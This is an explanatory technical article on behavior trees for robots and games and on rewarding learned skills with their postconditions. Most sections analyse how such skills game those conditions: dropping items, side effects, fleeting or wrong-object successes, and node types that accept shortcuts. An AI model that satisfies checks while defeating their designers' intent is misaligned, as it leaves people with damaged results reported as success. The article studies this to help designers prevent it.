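# Training behavior tree skills on their postconditions, and how learned skills game those conditions

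## Behavior trees, conditions and the reward for a learned skill

A behavior tree is a tree-shaped program that checks conditions many times a second to decide which skill controls a robot or game character. Game developers created the format to run computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted it. The skills at the ends of the branches can be hand-written code or neural networks that learn by trial and error. A learned skill needs a reward, a number that scores what it does. An obvious candidate is the condition the tree already uses to decide whether the skill has succeeded. But a condition such as "item placed" can become true in ways the designer would reject, and a reward based only on that condition does not discourage them.

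Behavior trees are appealing because a node's code contains nothing about what runs next. The node does its work and returns a result to its parent, much like a function call. In a finite state machine, an older alternative, each mode of behavior specifies which modes may follow it, so removing one mode means revising every transition that leads to it. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, a textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), compares those transitions to the "goto" statement of early programming languages. Its examples of behavior tree use include autonomous vehicles, the Amazon Picking Challenge and the social robot Jibo. In industrial robotics, Intrinsic's *Behavior trees*, a documentation page for the company's robot software, describes trees as the main way to specify what a robot does.

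### How a tree runs

A simulated warehouse makes a good example. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, built it for a small robot with wheels, an arm and a suction cup, which has to collect items and deliver them without colliding with a larger forklift. The robot has three skills, Move, Grasp and Place. Its tree checks whether the robot is Safe from the forklift and whether the conditions Have Item, At Goal and Item Placed hold. With one more check, Near Item, a tree for the job can look like this:

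```
Sequence
├─ Safe?
└─ Fallback
   ├─ Item Placed?
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ Fallback
      │  ├─ Have Item?
      │  └─ Sequence
      │     ├─ Fallback
      │     │  ├─ Near Item?
      │     │  └─ Move (to the item)
      │     └─ Grasp
      ├─ Fallback
      │  ├─ At Goal?
      │  └─ Move (to the goal)
      └─ Place
```

The root, the node at the top of the tree, sends a signal called a tick down the tree at a fixed rate. Each node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running. One such pass is also called a tick. Robots may tick about every tenth of a second, and games usually tick once per frame.

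The end nodes, or leaves, come in two types. A condition leaf checks whether something is true and immediately returns success or failure. It never returns running. An action leaf does something in the world and returns running while it is still at work, success when it has finished, and failure if it cannot finish. In this setting, the action leaves are the skills.

The inner nodes control which of their children are ticked. A Sequence ticks its children in order (top to bottom in the outline above, left to right in most published diagrams), stops at the first child that returns failure or running, and returns that value to its parent. It succeeds only if all its children succeed. A Fallback also ticks its children in order, but it stops at the first one that returns success or running, and it fails only if all of them fail. Many game libraries call this node a Selector, as LimboAI's *Introduction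 to Behavior Trees* does.

Suppose the robot starts far from both the item and the goal. The first tick reaches Safe, which returns success, so the Sequence at the top moves on to its other child. Item Placed, Have Item and Near Item all fail, so the tick reaches Move, which starts driving toward the item and returns running, and that value passes back up to the root. This repeats on each tick until the robot is close to the item. Then Near Item returns success, and the tick reaches Grasp instead of Move. Once the robot holds the item, Have Item succeeds but At Goal fails, so Move runs again, this time driving toward the goal. At the goal, the tick reaches Place. Once the item is in the right place, Item Placed returns success and the whole tree succeeds.

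Every tick starts again from the root, so the tree responds to changes instead of following a fixed script. If the item slips off the suction cup on the way to the goal, Have Item fails on the next tick and the tree goes back to fetching it. If a warehouse worker puts the item on the suction cup, the tree skips the fetching. If the forklift comes too close, Safe fails and so does the whole tree, which triggers an emergency stop in Rietz and colleagues' warehouse. Versions of Sequence and Fallback with memory do not recheck a child that has already finished. Colledanchise and Ögren advise using them only where no unexpected event can undo the finished work.

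A slightly more formal description helps once skills have to learn. Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, treat every node, and every subtree, as a pair: a controller, and a function *r* that assigns success, failure or running to each state *x* of the world. The set of all states in which a node reports success is its success region, *S*. The states in which it reports failure make up its failure region, *F*. The rules for the inner nodes then become statements about sets. For two children,

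- a Sequence succeeds in *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, the states where both children succeed;
- a Fallback succeeds in *S*₁ ∪ (*F*₁ ∩ *S*₂), the states where the first child succeeds, or where it fails and the second succeeds.

Each skill also has an operating region, the set of states in which the tree gives it control. For Place, these are the states where the robot is safe, at the goal, and holding an item it has not yet placed. Whether a state belongs to any of these regions depends only on the state itself, not on how the robot reached it.

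### Building the tree back from the goal

Designers can draw such a tree by hand or derive it from a table that lists each action's preconditions (what must hold before the action may start) and postcondition (what must hold for it to count as successful). The warehouse robot's table is short.

| Action | Preconditions | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Move (to the item) | none | Near Item |
| Grasp | Near Item | Have Item |
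| Move (to the goal) | none | At Goal |
| Place | Have Item, At Goal | Item Placed |

The derivation is called backward chaining, an old idea in automated planning that Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016) brought to behavior trees in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*. It begins with a tree that contains only the goal conditions, here a Sequence of Safe and Item Placed. Ticking this tree only reports whether the goal holds. The designer, or an algorithm, then takes a condition that fails, looks in the table for an action with that postcondition, and replaces the condition with a subtree. The subtree is a Fallback whose first child is the condition and whose second child is a Sequence of the action's preconditions followed by the action.

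In the warehouse this takes four replacements:

1. Item Placed becomes a Fallback of Item Placed and the Sequence (Have Item, At Goal, Place).
2. Have Item, which is now a precondition of Place, becomes a Fallback of Have Item and the Sequence (Near Item, Grasp).
3. Near Item becomes a Fallback of Near Item and Move (to the item).
4. At Goal becomes a Fallback of At Goal and Move (to the goal).

No skill has Safe as its postcondition, so no action in the table can make any remaining condition true, and the result is the tree in the outline. Colledanchise and colleagues work through nearly the same example, with a green cube and a goal area, and also need four expansions. Their table has stricter preconditions than the one above, requiring a collision-free path for MoveTo and an empty hand for Pick.

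In larger trees, several actions may share a postcondition. They all go under the same Fallback, which tries the next action if one fails. A new subtree may also conflict with an existing one. For example, if an obstacle blocks the robot's path while it carries the cube, the robot needs a free hand to clear the path, but the existing subtree has just used that hand to pick up the cube. Colledanchise and colleagues resolve the conflict by moving the new subtree earlier in the order, so that the robot puts the cube down, clears the path and then picks the cube up again.

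The published warehouse tree has a somewhat different layout. Its lower part is an implicit sequence, which is a Fallback that lists the steps in reverse. The tree first checks whether the job is done, then whether the last step can run, then whether the step before it can. The intended order of work is the same in both layouts: Move, Grasp, Move, Place.

"Postcondition" has a different meaning in some software. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library, "post-conditions" are scripts attached to a node. According to the source file *tree_node.cpp* on the Robot Operating System (ROS) documentation site, these scripts run after the node returns success or failure or is halted, and they do not change the value it returned. They are named `_onSuccess`, `_onFailure`, `_onHalted` and `_post`. The library's closest match for a planner's postcondition is a "pre-condition", `_successIf`, which makes a node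 report success without running. The match is only partial, because the library checks `_successIf` before the node starts and not while it is running. Other robotics work keeps the planner's meaning. *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks* (2022), for example, uses "post-conditions" as another word for a skill's effects.

### Learning by trial and error

Everything so far applies however a skill works inside. An engineer might program Grasp as a fixed series of arm movements, or train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that led to more reward.

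At each time step the learner observes the state and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network. In the warehouse, the observation consists of 37 numbers, including the positions of the arm's joints, the state of the suction cup, the position and speed of both vehicles, and the locations of the box and the goal. The learner chooses from 6,250 actions, each a combination of commands to the wheels, the arm and the suction cup. Training is divided into episodes, which are separate attempts that each run from a starting state to some stopping point.

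The learner is supposed to maximize the total reward over an episode and not just the next payment. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value function of a policy π estimates the total that it can expect from a given state:

V^π(*x*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards on the coming steps and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. A state from which success is near and likely has a high value.

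### The postcondition as reward

To turn the leaf Place into a learning problem, a designer has to settle where episodes start, what earns reward and when an episode ends. The tree suggests an answer to each question. Episodes start in Place's operating region, since those are the states in which it will get control. Rietz and colleagues obtain such states by running the skills that come earlier in the order. The reward comes from the postcondition. In its plain form, with *x*′ for the state after an action and *S* for the success region, the rule reads:

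- if *x*′ lies in *S*, the reward is *M*ₚ, a large positive number;
- otherwise, the reward is *M*ₜ, a small negative number.

The episode ends when the postcondition comes true, or when the learner runs out of steps or, in a game, dies. Kartašev and colleagues set *M*ₚ to 1000 and *M*ₜ to −0.1. (Their full definition adds a penalty for breaking certain other conditions in the tree, the active constraint conditions.)

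Ending the episode on success matters as much as the reward, because otherwise a policy could stay in the success region and collect 1000 on every step. It also matches the finished tree, where the next tick goes elsewhere once the postcondition holds.

The penalty per step is meant to discourage dawdling, but with these numbers its effect is mild. A policy that succeeds on its 100th step receives 1000 − 9.9 = 990.1, and one that succeeds on its 200th receives 980.1. Discounting favors speed much more strongly than the designer's explicit penalty does. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1000 on the 100th step is worth about 370 at the start of the episode, and on the 200th step about 135.

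Designers like this arrangement because the tree already needs the condition to run, so the reward is already written. Anyone who can follow the tree can also tell what the skill is rewarded for. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend explicit success conditions for much the same reason, before any learning is involved. Their example is an action called Unlock Door, which might return success or failure when the door is already unlocked, depending on who programmed it. An explicit condition next to the action removes the ambiguity. A neural network needs an explicit condition even more, because it has no built-in point at which it is finished.

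The reward is also modular. Grasp's reward depends only on Grasp's own condition, so a team can train the skill separately and reuse it in another tree.

The plain postcondition reward also has no distance terms to tune. Rietz and colleagues used such terms for their warehouse skills. Move earns reward for getting closer to its target and loses some for hitting walls and shelves. Grasp earns reward for bringing the arm closer to the item and for bringing the item closer to the desired grasping position, and Place for bringing the box closer to its destination. All three lose a little reward as time passes. Someone has to weigh these terms against each other, and a policy can do well on a distance term without ever finishing the job. But with the plain reward, the learner gets no signal of progress until it first reaches the success region by chance. In a long or delicate task that may never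 happen, which is a good practical reason to use distance terms. Because its skills use them, the warehouse example illustrates the behavior tree better than the plain reward.

### From hand-written rewards to rewards taken from the tree

Early combinations of reinforcement learning and behavior trees mostly learned which branch to try and left the skills themselves unchanged. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) describes several methods that reorder a node's children, or choose among them, based on each child's expected reward.

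Pereira and Engel (2015), in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, put learning into a single leaf, which they called a learning action node. The rest of the tree stays as the expert designed it, and the expert also chooses the node's states, actions and reward. In their test, a simulated agent carries three extinguishers, each of which works on only one of three types of fire, and has to learn which one to use on each. With a reward of +10 for putting out the fire and −10 otherwise, the node learned the matching while the rest of the tree kept calling its behaviors in the right order.

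Their other example is a robot node called "grab an object", with a positive reward for grabbing the object and a negative one for failing to. This reward is in effect a postcondition, but the expert writes it separately from whatever the tree checks, and nothing ensures that the two agree. Pereira and Engel did suggest using success and failure themselves as the reward, but only for a different kind of node, which learns to choose among its children.

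Kartašev and colleagues closed this gap for backward-chained trees by rewarding each skill when it achieves its postcondition in the action table. They point out that one could learn every skill in the tree from only a table of action names and conditions, without working code for any of the actions.

Some recent work still sets rewards by hand. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) lists one for each of its game character's learned skills. The skill Advance loses 0.001 per step and 0.01 for bumping into a wall, and gains 1.0 when the player comes into sight, which also ends the episode. Apart from the wall penalty, this reward has exactly the same form as the postcondition reward. Flee gains a small reward for every step and loses 1.0 if the player gets too close, because its job is to keep a condition true rather than to reach an end point.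 In other work, including *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) and *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a whole behavior tree computes the learner's reward.

### Gaming a condition

Suppose Item Placed checks only whether the item is in the goal area. The designer wants the robot to lower the item and release it gently, but during training the policy learns that it can also drop the item from a height. The item lands in the goal area, perhaps with a cracked corner, and Item Placed returns success.

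Dropping the item earns more than lowering it under the postcondition reward. If lowering takes 40 steps and dropping takes 5, the undiscounted totals are 996.1 for lowering and 999.6 for dropping. With γ = 0.99, the discounted final reward alone is about 676 for lowering and 961 for dropping. The learner has found the best policy for the reward it was given, so more training would only make the drop more reliable.

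A skill games a condition when it makes the condition true but violates the designer's intent, which covers everything the designer wanted from the skill, including what no condition checks. When a skill games its own postcondition, the tree reports success and moves on. In an ordinary failure, by contrast, the postcondition stays false, and if the skill breaks another condition in the tree, such as Safe, the tree detects that on the next tick.

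The problem rarely arises with hand-written skills. An engineer who programs Place writes the gentle lowering into the code, so Item Placed only has to detect whether the code succeeded. When the skill is learned from the plain reward, that check is nearly the whole description of what the designer wants.

The drop is a plausible but unobserved example of gaming. It comes from Rietz and colleagues, who write that a Place skill "might" learn to release the item from an unsafe height, and offer this as a possible reason why a skill trained without restrictions can get stuck when restrictions are added later. They measured completed tasks, time taken and broken conditions, but did not report release heights or damaged goods. Their Place skill also learned from a distance term rather than from the plain postcondition.

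## What a postcondition leaves unsaid

A postcondition divides the states of the world into those in which the skill has succeeded and those in which it has not. The designer's intent for Place also covers the whole run, from the tick that gives Place control until some time after the item has come to rest, and parts of the warehouse that have no bearing on Item Placed. The condition and the intent can differ on the path to the success region, side effects, how long the result lasts, and whether the condition became true for the right reason.

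### Four gaps between condition and intent

The path is everything the skill does before its condition becomes true. Suppose two runs of Place end with the item undamaged on the same spot. In one the robot lowered it, and in the other the robot swung it past a worker's head and let go. The final states are identical, so no condition on the final state can tell the runs apart. A rule about the path has to mention the order of events. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, write such rules for robot arms in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole sequences of states. Their rule for putting an object into something is

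□(PlaceInOnset → (¬Released U ObjInside)).

In words, whenever the robot starts to place the object, it must not release the object until it is inside. A warehouse version would forbid the robot to release the item until it rests on the floor. A designer could also keep an ordinary condition and add a record to the state, such as the hardest impact so far, but would have to think of the hazard first.

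A side effect is a change to something that the condition does not mention. Unlike a bad path, it remains in the final state. Examples include the cracked corner of a dropped item and a neighboring box that the arm pushes off a shelf. The best-known example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but that penalty does not cover other objects, such as a lamp. Side effects that do not stop the robot from finishing its task are typically hard to identify at design time, according to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020).

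A result may also fail to last. For example, an item lands on the edge of the goal area, Item Placed returns success, and a second later the item tips over the edge. Training ends the episode at the moment of success, so the policy keeps its reward of 1000 and is not penalized for the fall. In the finished tree, the next skill may have to deal with the fallen item. Some evaluations also don't check whether a result lasts. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning, counts an episode as successful if the success condition holds at any time step, so lifting an object briefly is enough, and describes this as consistent with earlier work. Huang and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the object eventually settle after every release.

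Finally, the condition may be true for the wrong reason. The software computes Item Placed from sensor readings, as a proxy for a fact about the world. If it checks only whether the item's position lies inside the goal area, the robot can satisfy it while still holding the item there. If it relies on a camera, a different box in the right spot may also satisfy it. *CriticHack* (2026) compared rewards on a drawer task with the same layout and learning algorithm. Successes and wrong-object failures rose together under reward models that score success from images, while only successes rose under the ground-truth success signal. One image-based model, Robometer, produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than the ground truth did. Although these models are learned and not hand-written conditions, a tree that used one in a condition leaf would have the same problem.

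*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a robot passes a goal check while violating a separate safety requirement. It tested four pretrained robot policies on 97 simulated tasks. With ordinary instructions, the policies reached the goal in 33.7% of attempts but did so safely in only 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. That share was about 87% in tasks where the robot first had to deal with a hazard in the starting scene, such as a bottle resting on the can it was about to move. It was about 51% where the hazard arose during the task and 84% where the final placement could be unstable. In one task of the last type, a robot that releases an orange too high above a plate can pass the goal check just before the orange rolls off.

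Luo and colleagues built every task to contain a direct but unsafe route to the goal, so 71% is not an estimate for everyday work. The policies also had no training on the goal checks, so the result shows that a policy can pass a check unsafely by accident. It does not show whether training on the check makes this happen more often, though the arithmetic of the reward suggests that it can.

### Why the fastest way in wins

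The plain postcondition reward is 1000 wherever the policy enters the success region, whether the item is intact or cracked. Two policies that reliably succeed therefore differ in reward only by how long they take.

Without discounting, the 40-step lowering from before returns 996.1, while a slightly slower drop of 8 steps returns 999.3, which is 3.2 more. These step counts are invented for illustration.

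A designer who notices the problem might add a penalty for hard landings, which has to exceed 3.2 to make lowering the better policy. If the robot detects damage only one time in ten, the average penalty is a tenth of the nominal one, so the nominal penalty has to exceed 32. That is small next to a reward of 1000, but discounting changes the calculation. Kartašev and colleagues trained their skills with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, at the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library, where the discount factor γ is 0.99.

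| | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Return from lowering (40 steps) | 996.1 | 672.5 |
| Return from dropping (8 steps) | 999.3 | 931.4 |
| Penalty above which lowering is better | 3.2 | about 278 |
| The same, if the robot detects one hard landing in ten | 32 | about 2,780 |
| Share of drops that must miss before lowering is better | 0.3% | 28% |

The last row assumes that a missed drop ends the attempt without the 1000. Without discounting, one miss in every 300 attempts is enough to cancel the drop's advantage, but with discounting the drop keeps its advantage even if it misses a quarter of the time.

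Researchers build small test worlds that contain this conflict between speed and care. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses one environment in which a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the desired behavior is to walk around it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent earns reward for reaching a goal behind a box. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, while a slightly longer route moves it in a way the agent can undo.

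Speed and care do not always conflict. If the gentlest way to place the item were also the quickest, the same reward would teach gentleness. If placing the item gently took no longer than dropping it, both policies would earn the same reward, and which one the robot learned would depend on chance. For Place, chance probably also favors the drop. Letting go takes a single command to the suction cup, while lowering the item takes a coordinated series of arm movements, so a policy that acts more or less at random is likely to find the drop first.

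### The frame problem

This difficulty is related to an older one in artificial intelligence, the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove, in formal logic, that a person who looks up a phone number and dials it will get into conversation. Their first premises were not enough, because they didn't guarantee that the person would still have the telephone after looking up the number, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add that separately. With *n* actions and *m* facts, there may be as many as *m* × *n* such additions to write.

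*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* illustrates the problem with a robot that drops an object. One axiom states that dropping something changes no object's color. Another states that an unbroken object stays unbroken if it is not fragile or is not the object the robot dropped. The axiom doesn't guarantee that a fragile object stays unbroken when the robot drops it, but only because whoever wrote the axiom thought about breakage.

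The same problem affects software, where programmers often specify procedures by their preconditions and postconditions. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) examines it. For example, a sorting procedure can satisfy "the list is in order" by emptying the list. The specification also has to rule out changes that the procedure should not make.

Planners usually avoid listing every unchanged fact by assuming, as a default, that an action changes only what its description mentions. Raymond Reiter proposed a formal version of this default in 1980. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz recounts that it was untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. Backward chaining relies on a similar default. Place's row in the action table lists one effect, Item Placed, so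 a designer who builds the tree from the table assumes that Place will not also knock over a shelf.

The assumption is reasonable when an engineer writes both the row and the code and can test one against the other. There is no such assurance for a learned policy. Training turns only the postcondition into a reward and leaves out the default, so the plain reward includes no penalty for knocking over the shelf. The default describes the planner's model of Place, but the trained policy may behave quite differently.

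*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls the avoidance of side effects a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and penalizing all the bad ones is impractical. The comparison is good up to a point. Logicians needed a compact way to describe a world in which most things stay the same, and Reiter's default solves that problem. It doesn't help a designer who trains a skill and has to make things stay the same, even though the reward may favor policies that disturb them.

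### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the mismatch between a reward and the designer's real preferences into mathematical form. Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

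*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, a reward is hackable relative to a second reward if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. For Place, the first is the plain postcondition reward and the second is a score for the designer's intent. Dropping the object earns more postcondition reward than lowering it, but the designer prefers lowering, so the plain reward is hackable in this sense.

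Skalse and colleagues' main theorem implies that no useful simplification of the designer's intent is completely safe if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, states that are all reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also contain open sets.

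Suppose a skill is rewarded only for meeting a yes-or-no condition, with no step cost or discounting, so that a policy's score is its probability of success. Suppose also that the designer values a gentle placement at 1, a drop at 0.5 and a failure at 0, and consider three policies, each of which always produces a different one of these outcomes. The condition ranks the gentle and dropping policies equally, with the failing policy below them. It ties two policies that the designer ranks differently but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it does not count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward a simplification.

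A policy that lowers the item gently 90% of the time and fails otherwise scores 0.9 by the designer's standard, well above the dropping policy's 0.5. Under the postcondition, it still scores 0.9 but the dropping policy scores 1, so the order is reversed. This is the normal situation, because learned policies have imperfect success rates. Even without any pressure to hurry, a rough method scores higher than a careful one if it is more reliable.

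For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction to the proof, which must also assume that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. A more practical limitation is that the theorem guarantees that the designer's intent has such a partner, but not that Item Placed is one.

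The theorems apply only loosely to the warehouse. Most of what the robot observes is continuous, so its state space is not finite. Intent about the path also depends on history, which violates the theorems' assumptions unless the state records what has happened. The definition applies more broadly because it requires only two rankings of the same policies.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable reward can train a perfectly good policy if learning never comes across the bad one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that we can know two rewards are hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for an unhackable reward too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold for true reward, below which hacking has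 occurred.

The threshold it proposes is the performance of a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For Place, whether the reward counts as hackable depends heavily on the choice of reference. The dropping policy is worse than an engineer's careful hand-written skill, so the reward is hackable by that standard, but dropping may well be an improvement on an untrained policy that rarely delivers anything. In that case the reward would not count as hackable, even though dropping can still crack corners.

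### Attributes that the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a harsher conclusion from a more specific model. The world has several attributes, and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's reward covers only some of the attributes and always rises when one of those increases. Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could earn more reward by giving up a little of it and spending the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, so the state would not be final. A second theorem gives conditions under which people end up arbitrarily worse off. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one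 omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way.

Both theorems need a reward that can keep rising, and a yes-or-no condition does not provide one. Once the robot has placed the item, the condition is met and the episode ends. The step penalty brings back part of the problem, because each step saved adds 0.1 to the reward. If the reward includes speed but omits gentleness, much of the first argument carries over, because the best policy gives up gentleness whenever doing so saves a step. But every placement takes at least one step, which limits how much the robot can gain from speed. The unbounded losses of the second theorem therefore do not follow, although the robot can still break the item.

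In the same model, the problem disappears if the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, because any gain in reward is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. A behavior tree at least includes a few of them in its other conditions, although how much a skill loses by breaking one of those conditions depends on where the condition is in the tree.

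### The case for a plain success condition

Defenders of the plain reward can reply that a hand-shaped one is worse, because its distance terms can reward a policy that never finishes the job. A plain success condition gives no reward outside the success region, so a designer looking for loopholes only has to consider ways into that region.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this view in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to bring its fingertip to a target, using three rewards. A guiding reward penalized distance from the target and added 1 for each step inside it. A contact reward gave 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. A minimum-time reward gave −1 for every step until the arm reached the target, which ended the episode. The minimum-time reward is close to the plain postcondition reward,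 but without the bonus at the end. It learned more slowly and less steadily than the guiding reward, but its final policies reached the target two to three times faster and stayed there longer. Vasan and colleagues also used it to train four real robots from camera images within two to three hours. They chose time limits so that an untrained policy would hit the target more than about ten times in 20,000 steps, which might not be possible for a delicate placement.

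The experiment is weaker support for the reply than it first appears. The contact reward also has no distance terms, yet its final policies did worse than those trained with the minimum-time reward, so leaving out distance terms cannot be the whole explanation. The success conditions also differed. A minimum-time episode ended only when the fingertip reached the target at nearly zero velocity, and policies trained with the other two rewards struggled to meet that requirement. The minimum-time condition therefore already included part of what Vasan and colleagues wanted, an arm that stops at the target.

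A designer could do the same for Place by requiring that the item is at rest and that the suction cup has released it. This would exclude an item that is still rolling or that the robot is holding over the goal area. A dropped item with a cracked corner would still pass, because it also comes to rest. To exclude that, the designer needs a check for damage or a penalty for hard landings. A hand-shaped reward can include such a penalty as easily as a distance term.

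## How the tree decides which shortcuts pay

A behavior tree affects what a policy gains from a shortcut in two ways. If a designer trains a single skill, such as Place, on its own postcondition, the inner nodes are not part of the reward, but they determine where the skill starts and what happens after it succeeds. A designer can also replace a whole subtree with one learned policy, as *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) describes, and reward that policy in the states where the original subtree would have reported success. The inner nodes then define the success region, and some types of node accept many more states than the designer probably intended.

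### What each node accepts as success

In Ögren and Sprague's example tree, two of the four top-level goals require a robot to put an object in a goal area and then drive to its charger. An ordinary Sequence rechecks Object At Goal on every tick while the robot drives. If the object falls off the edge of the goal area, the condition fails on the next tick and the robot turns back. The Sequence succeeds only in *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, where both conditions hold at once, so a policy for the whole subtree gains nothing from a placement that lasts one second.

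A Sequence with memory does accept that placement. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) writes out the node's logic as code. The node stores the index of its running child and starts from there on the next tick, so a finished child gets no more ticks until the whole Sequence returns success or failure. The robot would drive on to its charger, and the tree would report success with the object on the floor. In symbols, the node succeeds at time *t*₂ if *x*(*t*₂) lies in *S*₂ and *x*(*t*₁) lay in *S*₁ at some earlier time *t*₁.

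A Sequence with memory can also reward cruder shortcuts. Suppose its two steps are to pick up an item and to reach the goal, and the designer wants the robot to carry the item there. A policy can lift the item, drop it and drive to the goal without it, which is probably faster than carrying it.

Colledanchise and Ögren illustrate the proper use of memory with a production line, where an arm picks, moves and places objects while human operators make sure that nothing else changes. The tree doesn't need to recheck the grip because the object never slips. This depends on the arm's program being reliable. If a learned policy controls the arm instead, it may undo a finished step, and a Sequence with memory will not detect this.

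It is easy to choose the wrong version by accident, because the names differ between the textbook and BehaviorTree.CPP. Ghiorzi and colleagues compare them:

| Textbook name | Name in BehaviorTree.CPP | Rechecks finished children? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | ReactiveSequence | Yes |
| Sequence with memory | Sequence | No |
| Fallback | ReactiveFallback | Yes |
| Fallback with memory | Fallback | No |
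| Parallel | no equivalent | Yes |
| no equivalent | Parallel | No |

A designer who reads the textbook and then picks the library's plain Sequence therefore gets a node with memory. According to the library's documentation (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*), once a child returns running, the node does not tick the previous children again. Nav2, a navigation package for robots, adds a variant called PipelineSequence that does tick earlier children again, but a later child can keep running even when an earlier one has gone from success back to running.

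Libraries and papers also differ on how long the memory lasts. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) describes the most common rule, which clears the memory when the node itself returns success or failure. *BehaVerify* (2022), which presents a tool for verifying behavior trees, cites a version that also clears it when a node higher up returns success or failure.

Even an ordinary Sequence stops protecting a result once the root has succeeded. In the warehouse tree, Item Placed is the final goal, so there is no later step during which the tree would recheck it. Ögren and Sprague let the user decide what happens after success, and the user might shut the robot down or let it idle. If the user's program then stops ticking the tree, an item that tips over a second later still counts as delivered.

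A Fallback succeeds as soon as one of its children does, so completing the easiest child is enough. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a game character who wants to enter a house. Two actions share the postcondition Door Is Open: opening the door normally, which requires it to be unlocked, and breaking it open, which requires a crowbar and a weak door. The tree tries the normal way first. A policy that replaces the whole Fallback earns the same reward for either action, so it will learn to break the door if that takes fewer steps.

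Training the normal opening skill by itself does not remove the problem. Its postcondition is also Door Is Open, so a policy that rams the door earns the full reward. The tree does not check for a crowbar, because only the other action has that check.

Ögren and Sprague's robot has a different kind of shortcut. If it cannot place the object itself, it asks another agent to do it. The designer meant this as a last resort, but a policy trained on the whole subtree might ask every time unless the reward heavily penalizes asking.

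A Fallback used as an implicit sequence, like the lower part of the published warehouse tree, doesn't have this weakness. Its children are successive steps rather than alternatives. When Grasp succeeds, the robot holds the item, which allows a higher-priority step to take control before the Fallback can return success. Ögren and Sprague show that such a Fallback has the same success region as its final step.

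The textbook has a third inner node, the Parallel, which ticks all *N* of its children on every tick. It succeeds when at least *M* of them succeed and fails when *N* − *M* + 1 of them fail. With three children and *M* = 2, the success region is

(*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂) ∪ (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₃) ∪ (*S*₂ ∩ *S*₃).

Suppose a designer replaces Item Placed with a Parallel of three checks, In Goal Area, At Rest and Landed Softly, and sets the success threshold *M* to 2 to tolerate one faulty sensor reading. A dropped item that comes to rest in the goal area passes the first two checks, so the policy can ignore Landed Softly, the only check that would have excluded the drop.

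A lower threshold also shortens the task. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that if two children each finish within a known time, a Parallel with *M* = 1 finishes within the shorter of the two times, and one with *M* = 2 within the longer. Because the postcondition reward favors speed, it encourages a policy to concentrate on the quicker child.

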